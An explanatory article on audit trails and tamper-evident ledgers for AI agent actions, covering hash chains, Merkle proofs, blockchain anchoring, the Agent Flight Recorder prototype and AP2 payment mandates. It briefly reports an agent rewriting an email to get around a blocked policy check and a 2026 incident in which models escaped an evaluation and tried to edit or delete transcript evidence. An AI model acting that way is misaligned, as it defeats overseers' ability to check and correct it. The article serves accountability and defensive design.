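# Audit trails for AI decisions: what logs can prove about who authorised an action

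## What an audit trail records and what it is asked to prove

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone who was not present can later check what happened and who authorised it. Accountants use audit trails to trace a figure in a ledger back to the transactions behind it, and US health-privacy rules require hospitals to log access to patient files. Audit trails now also cover AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools. An agent can send email, run code or make payments, often on the basis of one general instruction. People who later dispute one of those actions usually have little evidence besides the logs, many of which the agent's own software wrote.

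Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, builds a teaching case around one such dispute. A firm states that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. On 6 March 2026 the agent emails an attachment to press@example.net. The agent's log contains a click of confirmation in the chat window under the account of a user called Alvarez, and the firm's mail gateway logged the delivery. But the firm's authorisation server, the system that issues permissions, has no record of a permission covering the email. Suppose, to sharpen the case, that the attachment was confidential and that Alvarez denies having agreed to send it. An investigator would want to know:

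1. Has anyone altered the record since the events took place?
2. Is the record complete?
3. Who authorised the email?
4. Did that person understand what they were authorising?
5. Why did the model act as it did?

Cryptography helps a great deal with alteration but much less with other problems. An unaltered record can still mislead by omission. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the log shows a customer database query followed by an outgoing email, which looks routine. The log omits the steps in between, in which a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell a routine run from one in which the agent got around the policy.

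According to Zhao, none of these records can establish what a person understood. The click shows only that an interface registered an event under Alvarez's account. A log can often narrow down the model's reasons by preserving the instructions the model received, the documents it read and any explanation it wrote. But an explanation is useful only if it reflects how the model actually worked, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers lack a ground truth against which to test that.

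### Logs, audit trails, provenance records and ledgers

Programs write ordinary logs for the people who maintain them. A line giving a tool's name and running time helps an engineer find a fault, and the software can overwrite it a week later without causing problems, but it rarely settles a dispute. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits both the query and the data returned. In their terms, the log covers the action, but an auditor cannot recover it.

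An audit trail has to carry the details on which a later dispute will turn. Brundage and colleagues define it as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing as well. There is not yet a settled list of what those details should be for agents. The nearest thing comes from Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has since adopted and replaced with its own version. The July text of this IETF (2026) draft requires each deployment to record at least:

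- the agent's identity, and the user or system it acts for;
- the tool or resource, the action requested and the decision on it;
- the time, with an identifier that ties related events together;
- any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later revocation.

Zhao points out that the working group's version of the list includes the action but still omits its arguments. A firm could satisfy it by recording that its agent had permission to send an email and sent one, without recording the address.

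A provenance record traces which model, data, configuration and earlier steps produced an output. For the disputed attachment, it would identify the version of the agent, the folder it read and the documents its summary drew on. An audit trail, by contrast, lists events in time order, which does not show whether one event depended on another. Nian and colleagues observe that traces of agent runs record what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the connections.

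An evidence ledger is an audit trail built for a reader who distrusts the organisation keeping it. It may contain the same entries as an ordinary audit trail and differ only in how they are protected. Nian and colleagues grade that protection in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The second level is an append-only log, which does not allow deletion or reordering, the third is a log whose entries are linked by hashes, and the fourth is a log that has digital signatures. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF goes further in tying the evidence to the action itself. A signed record fixes the exact bytes of the authorised request, and a paired closing record fixes a fingerprint of the request that the agent's system recorded as sent. If the two differ, something changed between approval and dispatch.

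### Who writes the records

Several systems handle Alvarez's instruction before the email arrives, and each can leave its own record. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, passes the instruction to the model. The model cannot send anything by itself, so it returns a tool call, which is a request for the harness to perform an action with specified arguments, here a recipient and an attachment. The harness shows Alvarez a confirmation button, then passes the call to the mail tool, and the gateway sends the message out of the firm.

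| Where the record arises | Who writes it | What it could show about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that serves the model | The text the model received and the tool call it returned |
| Harness | Software under the agent operator's control | The instruction, the tool call, Alvarez's click and the tool's reply |
| Authorisation server | The team that manages identities and permissions | Whether a person granted permission, for what, and until when |
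| Tool or gateway | The team or company that runs it | The recipient, the time and the fingerprint of the delivered file |
| Affected system | Here, the recipient's mail provider | That the message arrived |

A firm that runs the model on its own machines has no separate record from the model provider. The harness log is usually the fullest record, and also the one the operator controls most. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) accept that an agent's record of itself is useful for monitoring, but argue that it cannot by itself give an outsider proof which the operator cannot later disown. They want users, agents and services each to record their own part, linked by a shared identifier. The draft's May version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, adds that tools and services should record the request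 as they received it, not as the agent reported it, which matters for the email.

An independent record is a record of the same events kept by a party or system that the audited party does not control. Whether a record is independent depends on who is under suspicion. Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, so the firm's mail gateway and authorisation server are independent because other teams run them. That seems right for an internal inquiry. But a client suing the firm could reasonably see the logs from all three systems as the firm's own, and would look to an outsider, such as the recipient's mail provider.

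The confirmation and the missing permission are the two records that bear most directly on Alvarez's authority. A confirmation is a click or reply in the agent's own interface. The harness both displays the button and logs the click. A grant is a permission that an authorisation server issues and logs, and it specifies who may do what and until when. Under OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard that the IETF draft builds on, the user signs in to the server, typically in a web browser, and approves the access there. The server then gives the agent a code. The agent proves its identity, exchanges the code for an access token that names both the agent and the user it acts for, and presents the token to the tool.

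Under the draft, confirmations in the agent's window "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent must tie them to a grant. One way to do this is for the server to send a request to the user's phone, outside the agent's interface. A grant is better evidence than a click because a separate system has checked who the person was and kept the record. A grant may still prove little about a particular email because, according to the draft, access tokens typically have a broader scope than any one transaction needs. A grant that lets the agent "send email" would cover a message to a newspaper as well as one to the firm's lawyers.

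Authority often passes through several people, agents and tools before an action is taken, a sequence called the delegation chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Each of the three companies might hold an accurate log of its own step. But the user cannot tell which company to ask for a refund unless the logs share an identifier and record what each agent asked the next one to do.

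### How a log can show that someone has changed it

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and with a well-designed function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. With *h* for the hash function, *E* for an entry's contents and *H* for its hash, the rule is

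H₁ = h(0, E₁), H₂ = h(H₁, E₂), H₃ = h(H₂, E₃).

Here is a log of three entries for the disputed email. The fingerprints are invented and only four characters long, whereas those produced by SHA-256, a common function, have 64.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alvarez asks the agent to send the summary | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent calls the email tool, recipient press@example.net | 7c1e | b940 |
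| 3 | Email tool reports success | b940 | 2fd3 |

Someone now changes the recipient in entry 2 to the address of the firm's outside lawyer. An auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2 from the previous hash and the new contents, and gets e05a. The hash stored in the entry is still b940, so the check fails.

A more careful forger also replaces b940 with e05a in entry 2. That entry now passes its check, but entry 3 still lists b940 as the previous hash, so the link between them fails. The forger then corrects the link and recomputes the hash of entry 3, which changes from 2fd3 to 91c7. Now every check inside the log succeeds. The forger had to rewrite everything after the edit, but this takes a computer very little work.

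Digital signatures make the rewriting harder. A signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the logging software signs the hash of each entry, a forger without the key cannot sign e05a or 91c7, so the signatures on entries 2 and 3 fail. This protects the log against intruders and most employees, but not against whoever holds the key. In many firms that would be the agent's operator, the party an outsider wants to check. Nian and colleagues put signed logs at the top of their scale, but that ranking holds in a dispute with the operator only if somebody else keeps the key.

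A checkpoint can expose a forger who holds the signing key. Shortly after the email goes out, the log's writer sends the latest hash, 2fd3, to another party, such as an auditor or a client. The rewritten log ends in 91c7, and signing it again won't make it match. The other party needs only the four characters, so the firm can keep the log's contents confidential until a dispute arises. If a forger alters the log before the hash is sent, the checkpoint can't detect the change and certifies the false version.

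### An event never written, and a log cut short

All of these devices support integrity, the property that entries have not changed since the software wrote them. Completeness is the separate property that the software recorded every relevant event. Suppose the agent sent a second email two minutes after the first, by a route that the harness did not log. The three entries would still link to one another, the signatures would verify, and the last hash would match the checkpoint, because the missing event was never part of the chain. The gateway's delivery log would reveal the omission, since it would list two emails where the agent's log has one. Zhao proves formally that no protection of the agent's own entries can replace such a comparison. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written. If the harness logs a click that Alvarez never made, that entry will still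 verify.

Loss at the end of a log is easier to deal with. If entry 3 is lost, the remaining two entries still form a sound chain ending in b940. An auditor who holds the checkpoint 2fd3 will see that the log no longer reaches it, but if the last checkpoint dates from entry 2, the auditor will see nothing wrong. Entries made since the last checkpoint are therefore at risk, and a firm that lodges a checkpoint once a day could lose up to a day's events without the auditor noticing.

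*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 conference paper by Schneier and Kelsey, adds a closing record to the log. The machine replaces its secret key after every entry. When the log ends properly, the machine writes a final entry with the time and then destroys the key. Someone who seizes the machine afterwards cannot forge an earlier ending, and a log that stops without a closing record gives reason to investigate.

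They also acknowledge limits. An attacker who controls the machine can make it write anything. Cryptography can expose deletions, but preventing them requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a paper printout. They mention that the investigator Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Their guarantee covers the entries that a trustworthy machine wrote before an attacker took control of it. That fits an intrusion well, but it fits the disputed email less well, because the operator's software may be in doubt from the first entry.

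### From time-stamps to AI audit trails

The techniques used in these audit trails are much older than AI agents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) sought a digital equivalent of the inventor's laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert a backdated idea. In one of their schemes, a time-stamping service signs a certificate for the hash of each document and includes details of the previous certificate, so anyone who doubts a date can check it against the next customer's certificate. They conceded that one fraud remained possible, which was to forge a chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Stornetta and co-authors (1992) then stated the principle behind the checkpoint, that proving a document existed by a certain time requires using it to cause an event others can observe. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support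 Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) developed their method for logs on machines that an attacker might capture. Brundage and colleagues (2020) proposed audit trails for AI, citing the flight data recorders of commercial aircraft as a precedent. They said the mechanism was not yet mature in AI and urged standards bodies to work out requirements for safety-critical uses.

Six years later, Nian and colleagues judged that most deployed agent systems still could not show with confidence what had happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered a tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record. Speed is probably not the obstacle, since checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in their tests.

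## A tamper-evident ledger for agents: the Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a prototype ledger for AI agents that combines a hash chain with checkpoints on a public blockchain. The software, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts an agent's tool calls and records each action. They built it for disputes in which the operator may have a motive to rewrite the log, for example when one company's agent passes a task to another's and the companies later disagree about who authorised the result. They acknowledge that the cryptography is standard, so the prototype is a fair guide to what such ledgers can do.

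### What the recorder captures

Each entry has eight fields. For the email in Alvarez's name, they would hold roughly the following.

| Field | Contents for the disputed email |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call that the model proposed, with recipient and attachment |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that the software checked, their verdicts and the policy version |
| Human approval | The approver's identity, the prompt on the screen and the time |
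| Execution | The call that actually went to the mail tool, with its exact parameters |
| Effects | The mail tool's reply or error |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents the agent had retrieved, and whether it was running in testing or production |
| Code provenance | Hashes identifying the versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that asked for the email, and the authority it passed on |

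An auditor can compare the first field with the fourth to see whether the call that ran was the one the model proposed. Both fields include the arguments, which the IETF's minimum list leaves out. The approval field preserves the prompt, so an investigator would at least know what Alvarez could have read before clicking. But a name in that field is only text that the recorder received. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that real deployments add a signature or token tying the approver to the action.

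The Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Reasoning varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. Someone who wants to know why a model sent an email would therefore have the documents it drew on but not the reasoning it generated.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a keyword search for policy checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A query on the structured fields returned only the right entry. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, and they concede that the search tool accounts for part of the improvement.

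### Fixing the form of an entry

A hash depends on the exact bytes of an entry. Two programs can write the same entry with the fields in a different order, or write 1 as 1.0, and get different hashes. A verifier could not tell this from tampering, so the recorder uses deterministic CBOR, a compact binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers.

The recorder then separates each entry's content, called the payload, from a short record about it. The record holds a sequence number, the hash of the payload, the hash of the previous record and a few readable details such as the tool's name and the time. All later hashing uses these records, so the payloads can stay in a separate, encrypted store. Agents often run several tool calls at once. The recorder puts them in a single order but can mark them as concurrent, so an auditor does not mistake the order in which they were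 recorded for cause and effect.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To prove that an entry belongs to a hash chain, the operator has to supply all of the chain between that entry and a checkpoint. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that this could take 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events. Their own design needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

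It uses a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. Suppose that the agent took eight actions for Alvarez and that the email was the seventh:

```
                     H₁₋₈ (root)
            H₁₋₄                   H₅₋₈
      H₁₋₂        H₃₋₄       H₅₋₆        H₇₋₈
     H₁  H₂      H₃  H₄     H₅  H₆      H₇  H₈
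```

The subscripts show which entries each hash covers, so H₇₋₈ = h(H₇, H₈) and H₅₋₈ = h(H₅₋₆, H₇₋₈). A client of the firm already holds the root as a checkpoint. The firm now discloses entry 7 together with an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: H₈, H₅₋₆ and H₁₋₄. The client

1. hashes entry 7 to get H₇;
2. combines H₇ with H₈ to get H₇₋₈;
3. combines H₅₋₆ with H₇₋₈ to get H₅₋₈;
4. combines H₁₋₄ with H₅₋₈ and compares the result with the root.

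If the firm had changed the recipient after lodging the root, H₇ would be different and the comparison would fail. The client learns nothing about the other seven entries except some hashes. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about twenty hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

### Consistency between two checkpoints

An inclusion proof relates one entry to one checkpoint. A client who holds two checkpoints will also want to know whether the later log only adds entries to the earlier one. Suppose the client received one root after entry 6, just before the email, and another after entry 8. The root of the six-entry tree was h(H₁₋₄, H₅₋₆). For a consistency proof, the firm supplies H₁₋₄, H₅₋₆ and H₇₋₈. The client combines the first two to reproduce the old root, then combines H₅₋₆ with H₇₋₈, and H₁₋₄ with the result, to reproduce the new one. If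 both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the firm had rewritten entry 5 between the two checkpoints, it could not find hashes that produce both roots.

These proofs also stay short. *RFC 9162* gives an upper limit of ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of *n* entries, or 21 for a million. But the client must have kept the old root. Without one, an operator can recalculate the whole tree undetected, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains.

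*RFC 9162* specifies the second version of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that tie websites to their encryption keys. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari expect a certificate to come with signed receipts from at least two logs. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, check the logs for certificates they never requested. Crosby and Wallach stress that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines, and it is less obvious yet who would examine an agent's ledger. The recipient of an agent's email, for example, may not know that the ledger exists.

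### From batch to anchor

The Agent Flight Recorder builds a new tree for each batch of events instead of extending a single tree. Most of the tests used batches of 100. When batch *t* is full, the recorder computes its Merkle root *M* and combines it with the result for the previous batch:

Rₜ = h(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

If someone deletes an entire batch, the next value of *R* no longer matches anything before it. To anchor a batch, the recorder sends Rₜ to an outside system, in this case a blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers maintain and that is very hard for any one party to rewrite. A small program on the blockchain stores the 32-byte value, a pointer to the previous value, the time, the batch number and the account that sent them. The entries stay with the operator.

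To check an event, an auditor needs its record, an inclusion proof and a reference to the anchor. The auditor works up the tree (seven hashes for a batch of 100) and combines the result with the previous batch's value to obtain Rₜ. The auditor then compares Rₜ with the value on the blockchain and confirms that the anchors point back to one another without a gap. These checks don't require seeing the payload. If the operator also discloses the payload, the auditor decrypts it and checks that its hash matches the one in the record. The software returns a verdict of verified, tampered or incomplete.

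Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. They added the protections one at a time.

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

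Each attack was tested at ten positions, so 100% means ten out of ten. A plain log detected nothing, and no version raised a false alarm. The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle batches caught these changes because the sealed batch had kept the final entry's hash, but this works only if the attacker cannot also replace the sealed batch.

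In a fork, the operator keeps two versions of the log with a common beginning and shows them to different people. Each version passes every internal check. The anchor exposes the second version because its batches produce different roots from those already on the blockchain.

### Keyed chains, and who holds the key

A log can resist some forgers without any outside party if the chain depends on a secret. An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) is a fingerprint that a program computes from data and a secret key, so someone without the key cannot produce a valid one. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, uses HMACs to protect a log of "Accountability Proof Blocks", which are signed records of a person's decision about whether a halted agent may resume. With *K* for the key and *T* for the fingerprint of entry *i*, the rule is

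Tᵢ = HMAC(K, i, Eᵢ, Tᵢ₋₁).

Fernandez tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each:

- changing a field in a middle entry;
- deleting the middle entry;
- swapping the first two entries;
- replacing a fingerprint with random characters;
- forging the first entry's fingerprint and copying it into the second entry, so that the link still appeared to hold.

The verifier detected all 500 attempts. The last method resembles the careful forgery that defeats an ordinary hash chain, but it failed here because the attacker did not have *K*, which an operator usually would have. None of the five methods removed entries from the end of the log. The result is good evidence that the code works as Fernandez designed it to, but little evidence of how the log would hold up in a dispute with whoever runs it.

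Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) are more open than most about that situation in *BioFirewall*. Their software screens AI-generated plans for editing human genomes and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. In the current release, the same administrators control both the log and the program that verifies it. They could cut the log short, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain, and the verifier would accept the result. Adding a key would stop an attacker who can write to the log but does not hold the key.

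Truncation needs a different remedy because, in their words, "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". BioFirewall's verifier can accept a checkpoint and an entry count from outside, but its developers do not run an outside store to hold these values.

HMACs have another drawback in a dispute between organisations. The verifier needs the same key as the writer, so an operator who lets an outsider check the log also lets them forge it. Digital signatures avoid this because outsiders can check the log with a public key, which can't be used to sign entries.

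Schneier and Kelsey's method of replacing the key after every entry protects older entries from an intruder who later takes over the machine, but the protection depends on how the logger is built. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an earlier system that stored its fingerprints unencrypted beside the entries. An intruder could delete the latest entries and present an old fingerprint as the current one. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the stored fingerprints. Even a cryptographically sound ledger can have large gaps if the computer is busy. Zhao and colleagues found that competing loggers lost between 31% and 98% of entries under heavy load, with no attacker involved, whereas Nitro lost almost none.

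### What an outside anchor adds

An anchor is a checkpoint that outsiders can look up. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), it proves only that the anchored data existed no later than the time of the anchor. It does not establish when the event took place or whether the software recorded it faithfully. Compromised software could discard a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. Zhao cites a test in which a harness's own hash chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

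In their threat model, Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt Schneier and Kelsey's limit, under which the recorder protects only what it wrote before an attacker took over the machine. Even those entries are protected only if the anchored values are still available, the verifier's keys and any outside monitors are uncompromised, or a copy of the log from before the attack exists elsewhere.

A dishonest operator controls the machine from the first entry, so the anchor mainly stops it from changing its story later. This is still useful, because a firm that anchors its log every few minutes has to commit to an account of the email before it knows whether anyone will dispute it.

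The agent itself may also tamper with the log. Brömme's proposal responds to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped an isolated internal cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to outside systems, including some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. An agent that can reach its own log may be able to change it, which is a reason to send checkpoints elsewhere even when everyone trusts the operator.

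The outside party can be a blockchain, but Bindschaedler and colleagues reserve that option for parties who have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. For an internal audit, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. The researchers suggest that a time-stamping service or a public log like those of Certificate Transparency may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They did not test these alternatives against their own system. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes an internet format in which an independent custodian keeps the log.

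Even with a blockchain, the parties must agree in advance which contract and which account are the operator's official ones. Otherwise an operator could anchor two versions of the log from two accounts and, in a dispute, disclose the more convenient one.

Outside logs can also be unreliable. Laurie and colleagues accept that a misbehaving certificate log can show different views to different clients, and therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, a log failed to add a certificate for which it had issued a receipt.

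Another log failed because a single flipped bit changed one stored hash. O'Brien (2021) explains in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that repairing the log would have meant finding data that matched the wrong hash, which is computationally infeasible. Operators also close logs deliberately. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs in February 2026. A firm that may need its evidence years later should keep copies of the roots and proofs instead of relying on one outside log to survive.

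### The window before anchoring and what it costs

Someone who controls the machine can rewrite a batch until the recorder anchors it. Smaller batches shorten this period but require more blockchain transactions. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation each anchor needed on a test network, then estimated the price of anchoring 100,000 events at one per second.

| Events per anchor | Window | Cost on Ethereum's main network | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
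|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures depend on assumed fees and an assumed price for Ethereum's currency, both of which fluctuate. Still, anchoring on the cheaper network costs so little that a firm could probably afford to do it every few seconds.

The steady rate of one event per second is less realistic. Alvarez's agent took only eight actions, which would not fill even the smallest batch in the table. If the recorder closed batches only when they were full, someone could rewrite the record of the email until the agent's next job. A firm could also close batches on a timer. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events, such as approvals and data transfers, immediately or individually, and batching routine messages periodically.

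Outages and deliberate delay can also widen the window. When the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps acting, but its actions remain unanchored. An operator might hold back an anchor while deciding what the log should contain, so someone outside has to watch for late anchors. Certificate Transparency allows a much longer delay, usually 24 hours according to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*, but its logs issue a signed receipt at once. If the certificate never appears, whoever holds the receipt can prove that it was not added to the log as promised.

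The recorder adds little load to the agent's own computer. For each event, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and stored 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The paper's abstract overstates the overhead by presenting the totals of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as additions. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign the anchor.

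### Keeping personal data out of the ledger

The recorder puts only the batch values on the blockchain, because a permanent public record should not contain Alvarez's name or a confidential attachment. The operator's log holds hashes and the readable details, and the encrypted payloads are stored separately. If the content behind a hash is short and predictable, someone who has the hash can still discover the content by trying likely values until one matches.

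The recorder derives a separate encryption key for each payload from a batch key, which it derives from a master secret. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys for those three and cannot work out the rest. This protection depends on a cooperative audit, since a court that obtained the batch key could read every payload in the batch.

The layers of keys complicate deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have a firm erase data about them, whereas a tamper-evident log is designed to expose erasure. The usual compromise is to keep the hash and destroy the key, which makes the payload unreadable. But the firm can derive an event's key again from the batch key, and the batch key from the master secret, so deleting either key achieves nothing while the firm still has what it was derived from. Bindschaedler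 and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the regulation, because the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the firm's retention policy and what the remaining details reveal.

Erasure also removes evidence that someone may need later. If the firm destroyed the key to the email's payload, the ledger would still show when the agent called the mail tool, but an auditor could no longer read the recipient's address from it.

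## Signed payment mandates and delegated permissions

The Agent Flight Recorder can store an approver's name, but the name alone does not prove that person approved anything. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to provide that proof for purchases by having the user sign the terms. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops online login standards.

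Card payments on the web assume that a person clicks "buy" on a site they trust. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists what becomes uncertain when an agent buys instead: whether the user authorised the purchase, whether the request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if it does not. The protocol addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. A merchant can check the signature without trusting the agent.

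The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or message makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. They therefore treat every model as a potential attacker and require deterministic code to do all the checking.

### What each mandate fixes

Besides the user, a purchase involves five roles, although one company may play several of them. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant sells them, and a payment processor takes the money for the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software, shows the user the terms and obtains their consent.

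The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the wallet, the processor and sometimes the card network. Each mandate can be closed, authorising one specific purchase, or open, setting limits within which the agent may choose a purchase later.

| Signed record | Who signs | What it fixes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | The order, typically items, prices and total | Merchant, when the order comes back |
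| Closed checkout mandate | User if present, otherwise the agent | The merchant's signed checkout and its hash | Merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | User if present, otherwise the agent | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the card or account | Wallet, processor and sometimes card network |
| Open checkout mandate | User | Acceptable products, quantities and merchants, and the agent's public key | Merchant |
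| Open payment mandate | User | Limits on amount, payee, card and date, and the agent's public key | Wallet, processor and sometimes card network |
| Receipts | Merchant for the checkout, processor for the payment | Acceptance or rejection, and the hash of the mandate | Whoever resolves a dispute |

The hash of the checkout links the two closed mandates, so if a thief attached a stolen payment mandate to a different order, the hashes would not match. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that AP2 works with, the checkout mandate must also contain the merchant's signature. According to UCP, the buyer's side therefore signs data that includes the merchant's signature, so neither party can later claim that the price was different.

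Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant verifies the signatures, confirms that the hash in the mandate matches the checkout it sent for approval, and checks that the order is within any limits in an open mandate. The wallet verifies the payment mandate before it releases a payment credential, and the processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout. If their software does not recognise one of the limits, they must treat the check as failed.

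The value of a user's signature as evidence depends on whose key makes it. In one version, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a credential, and the trusted surface signs with the key attached to it. In the other, the company that provides the agent displays the terms in its own app and signs with its own key, which it must keep out of the agent's reach. Even then, if the user and the company disagree about whether the user consented, the signature is only the company's own claim that the user did.

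### A purchase with the user present

One of the documentation's sample orders is for an adult Holland Lop rabbit at $150. If the user is available to approve it, the purchase runs as follows:

1. The agent assembles the order, and the merchant signs a checkout for one rabbit at $150.
2. The agent selects a card from those the wallet offers and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the merchant, the item and the total. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
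4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the current order and sends the token to its processor.
6. The processor checks the payment mandate, takes the payment and signs a receipt. The merchant signs a receipt for the order.

Suppose the user later denies ordering a rabbit. The merchant produces the checkout mandate and its receipt, and the wallet or the processor produces the payment mandate and its receipt. An investigator recomputes the hash of the checkout and confirms that both mandates contain it and that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, someone with access to the user's key signed for this item, at this price, from this merchant. That is much better evidence than the firm had in Alvarez's case, where the only sign of approval was a click in the agent's own window.

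AP2 overstates what mandates that pass these checks can prove when it says they can serve as "evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". A signature shows what the software signed, but the user may have approved without reading, or someone else may have been holding the phone. In the rabbit example, the agent's request contains the wording for the confirmation screen and the contents of the mandates as separate objects. The protocol requires the trusted surface to show the user what the mandates contain, but the listed dispute checks do not compare the mandates with the wording on the screen. An investigator who wanted to know what the user saw would also need the original request.

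The mandates also leave out the conversation that led to the purchase. If the agent had promised that the rabbit was vaccinated and the checkout did not mention it, the signed records would not include the promise. The protocol does not specify how long anyone must keep the mandates or how a user could retrieve them, so a user might have to rely on the merchant to produce the evidence.

### A purchase under a standing instruction

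In another sample order, the agent may buy a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers for up to $200 while the user is away. Before leaving, the user signs an open checkout mandate for one pair of this exact product from one named merchant. The user also signs an open payment mandate for up to $200, payable to the same merchant and valid only with that checkout mandate. Both mandates contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.

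The agent finds the sneakers at $199, signs the closed mandates with its own key, and sends them along with the open ones. The merchant can now trace the order back to the user, because the user signed the open mandate, the open mandate names the agent's key, and the agent signed the order with that key. The merchant checks the product, while the wallet and the processor check that 19,900 cents is within the limit of 20,000. At $205, the wallet would not release the payment credential. Because the price limit is in the payment mandate, the merchant does not need to know how much the user was willing to pay.

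In a dispute, these records prove that the user approved the limits and that the order fell within them, so a user who complains that $199 was too much would have a weak case. But they are little evidence of whether the limits matched what the user wanted. In the documentation's example, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The protocol defines limits for prices, merchants and products, but not for distance from a stage. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a merchant whose software does not recognise one must refuse the order or ask the user to return. The agent could instead list the product codes of seats it considers close enough. The records would then show which seats the user had approved, but not the request the agent was interpreting.

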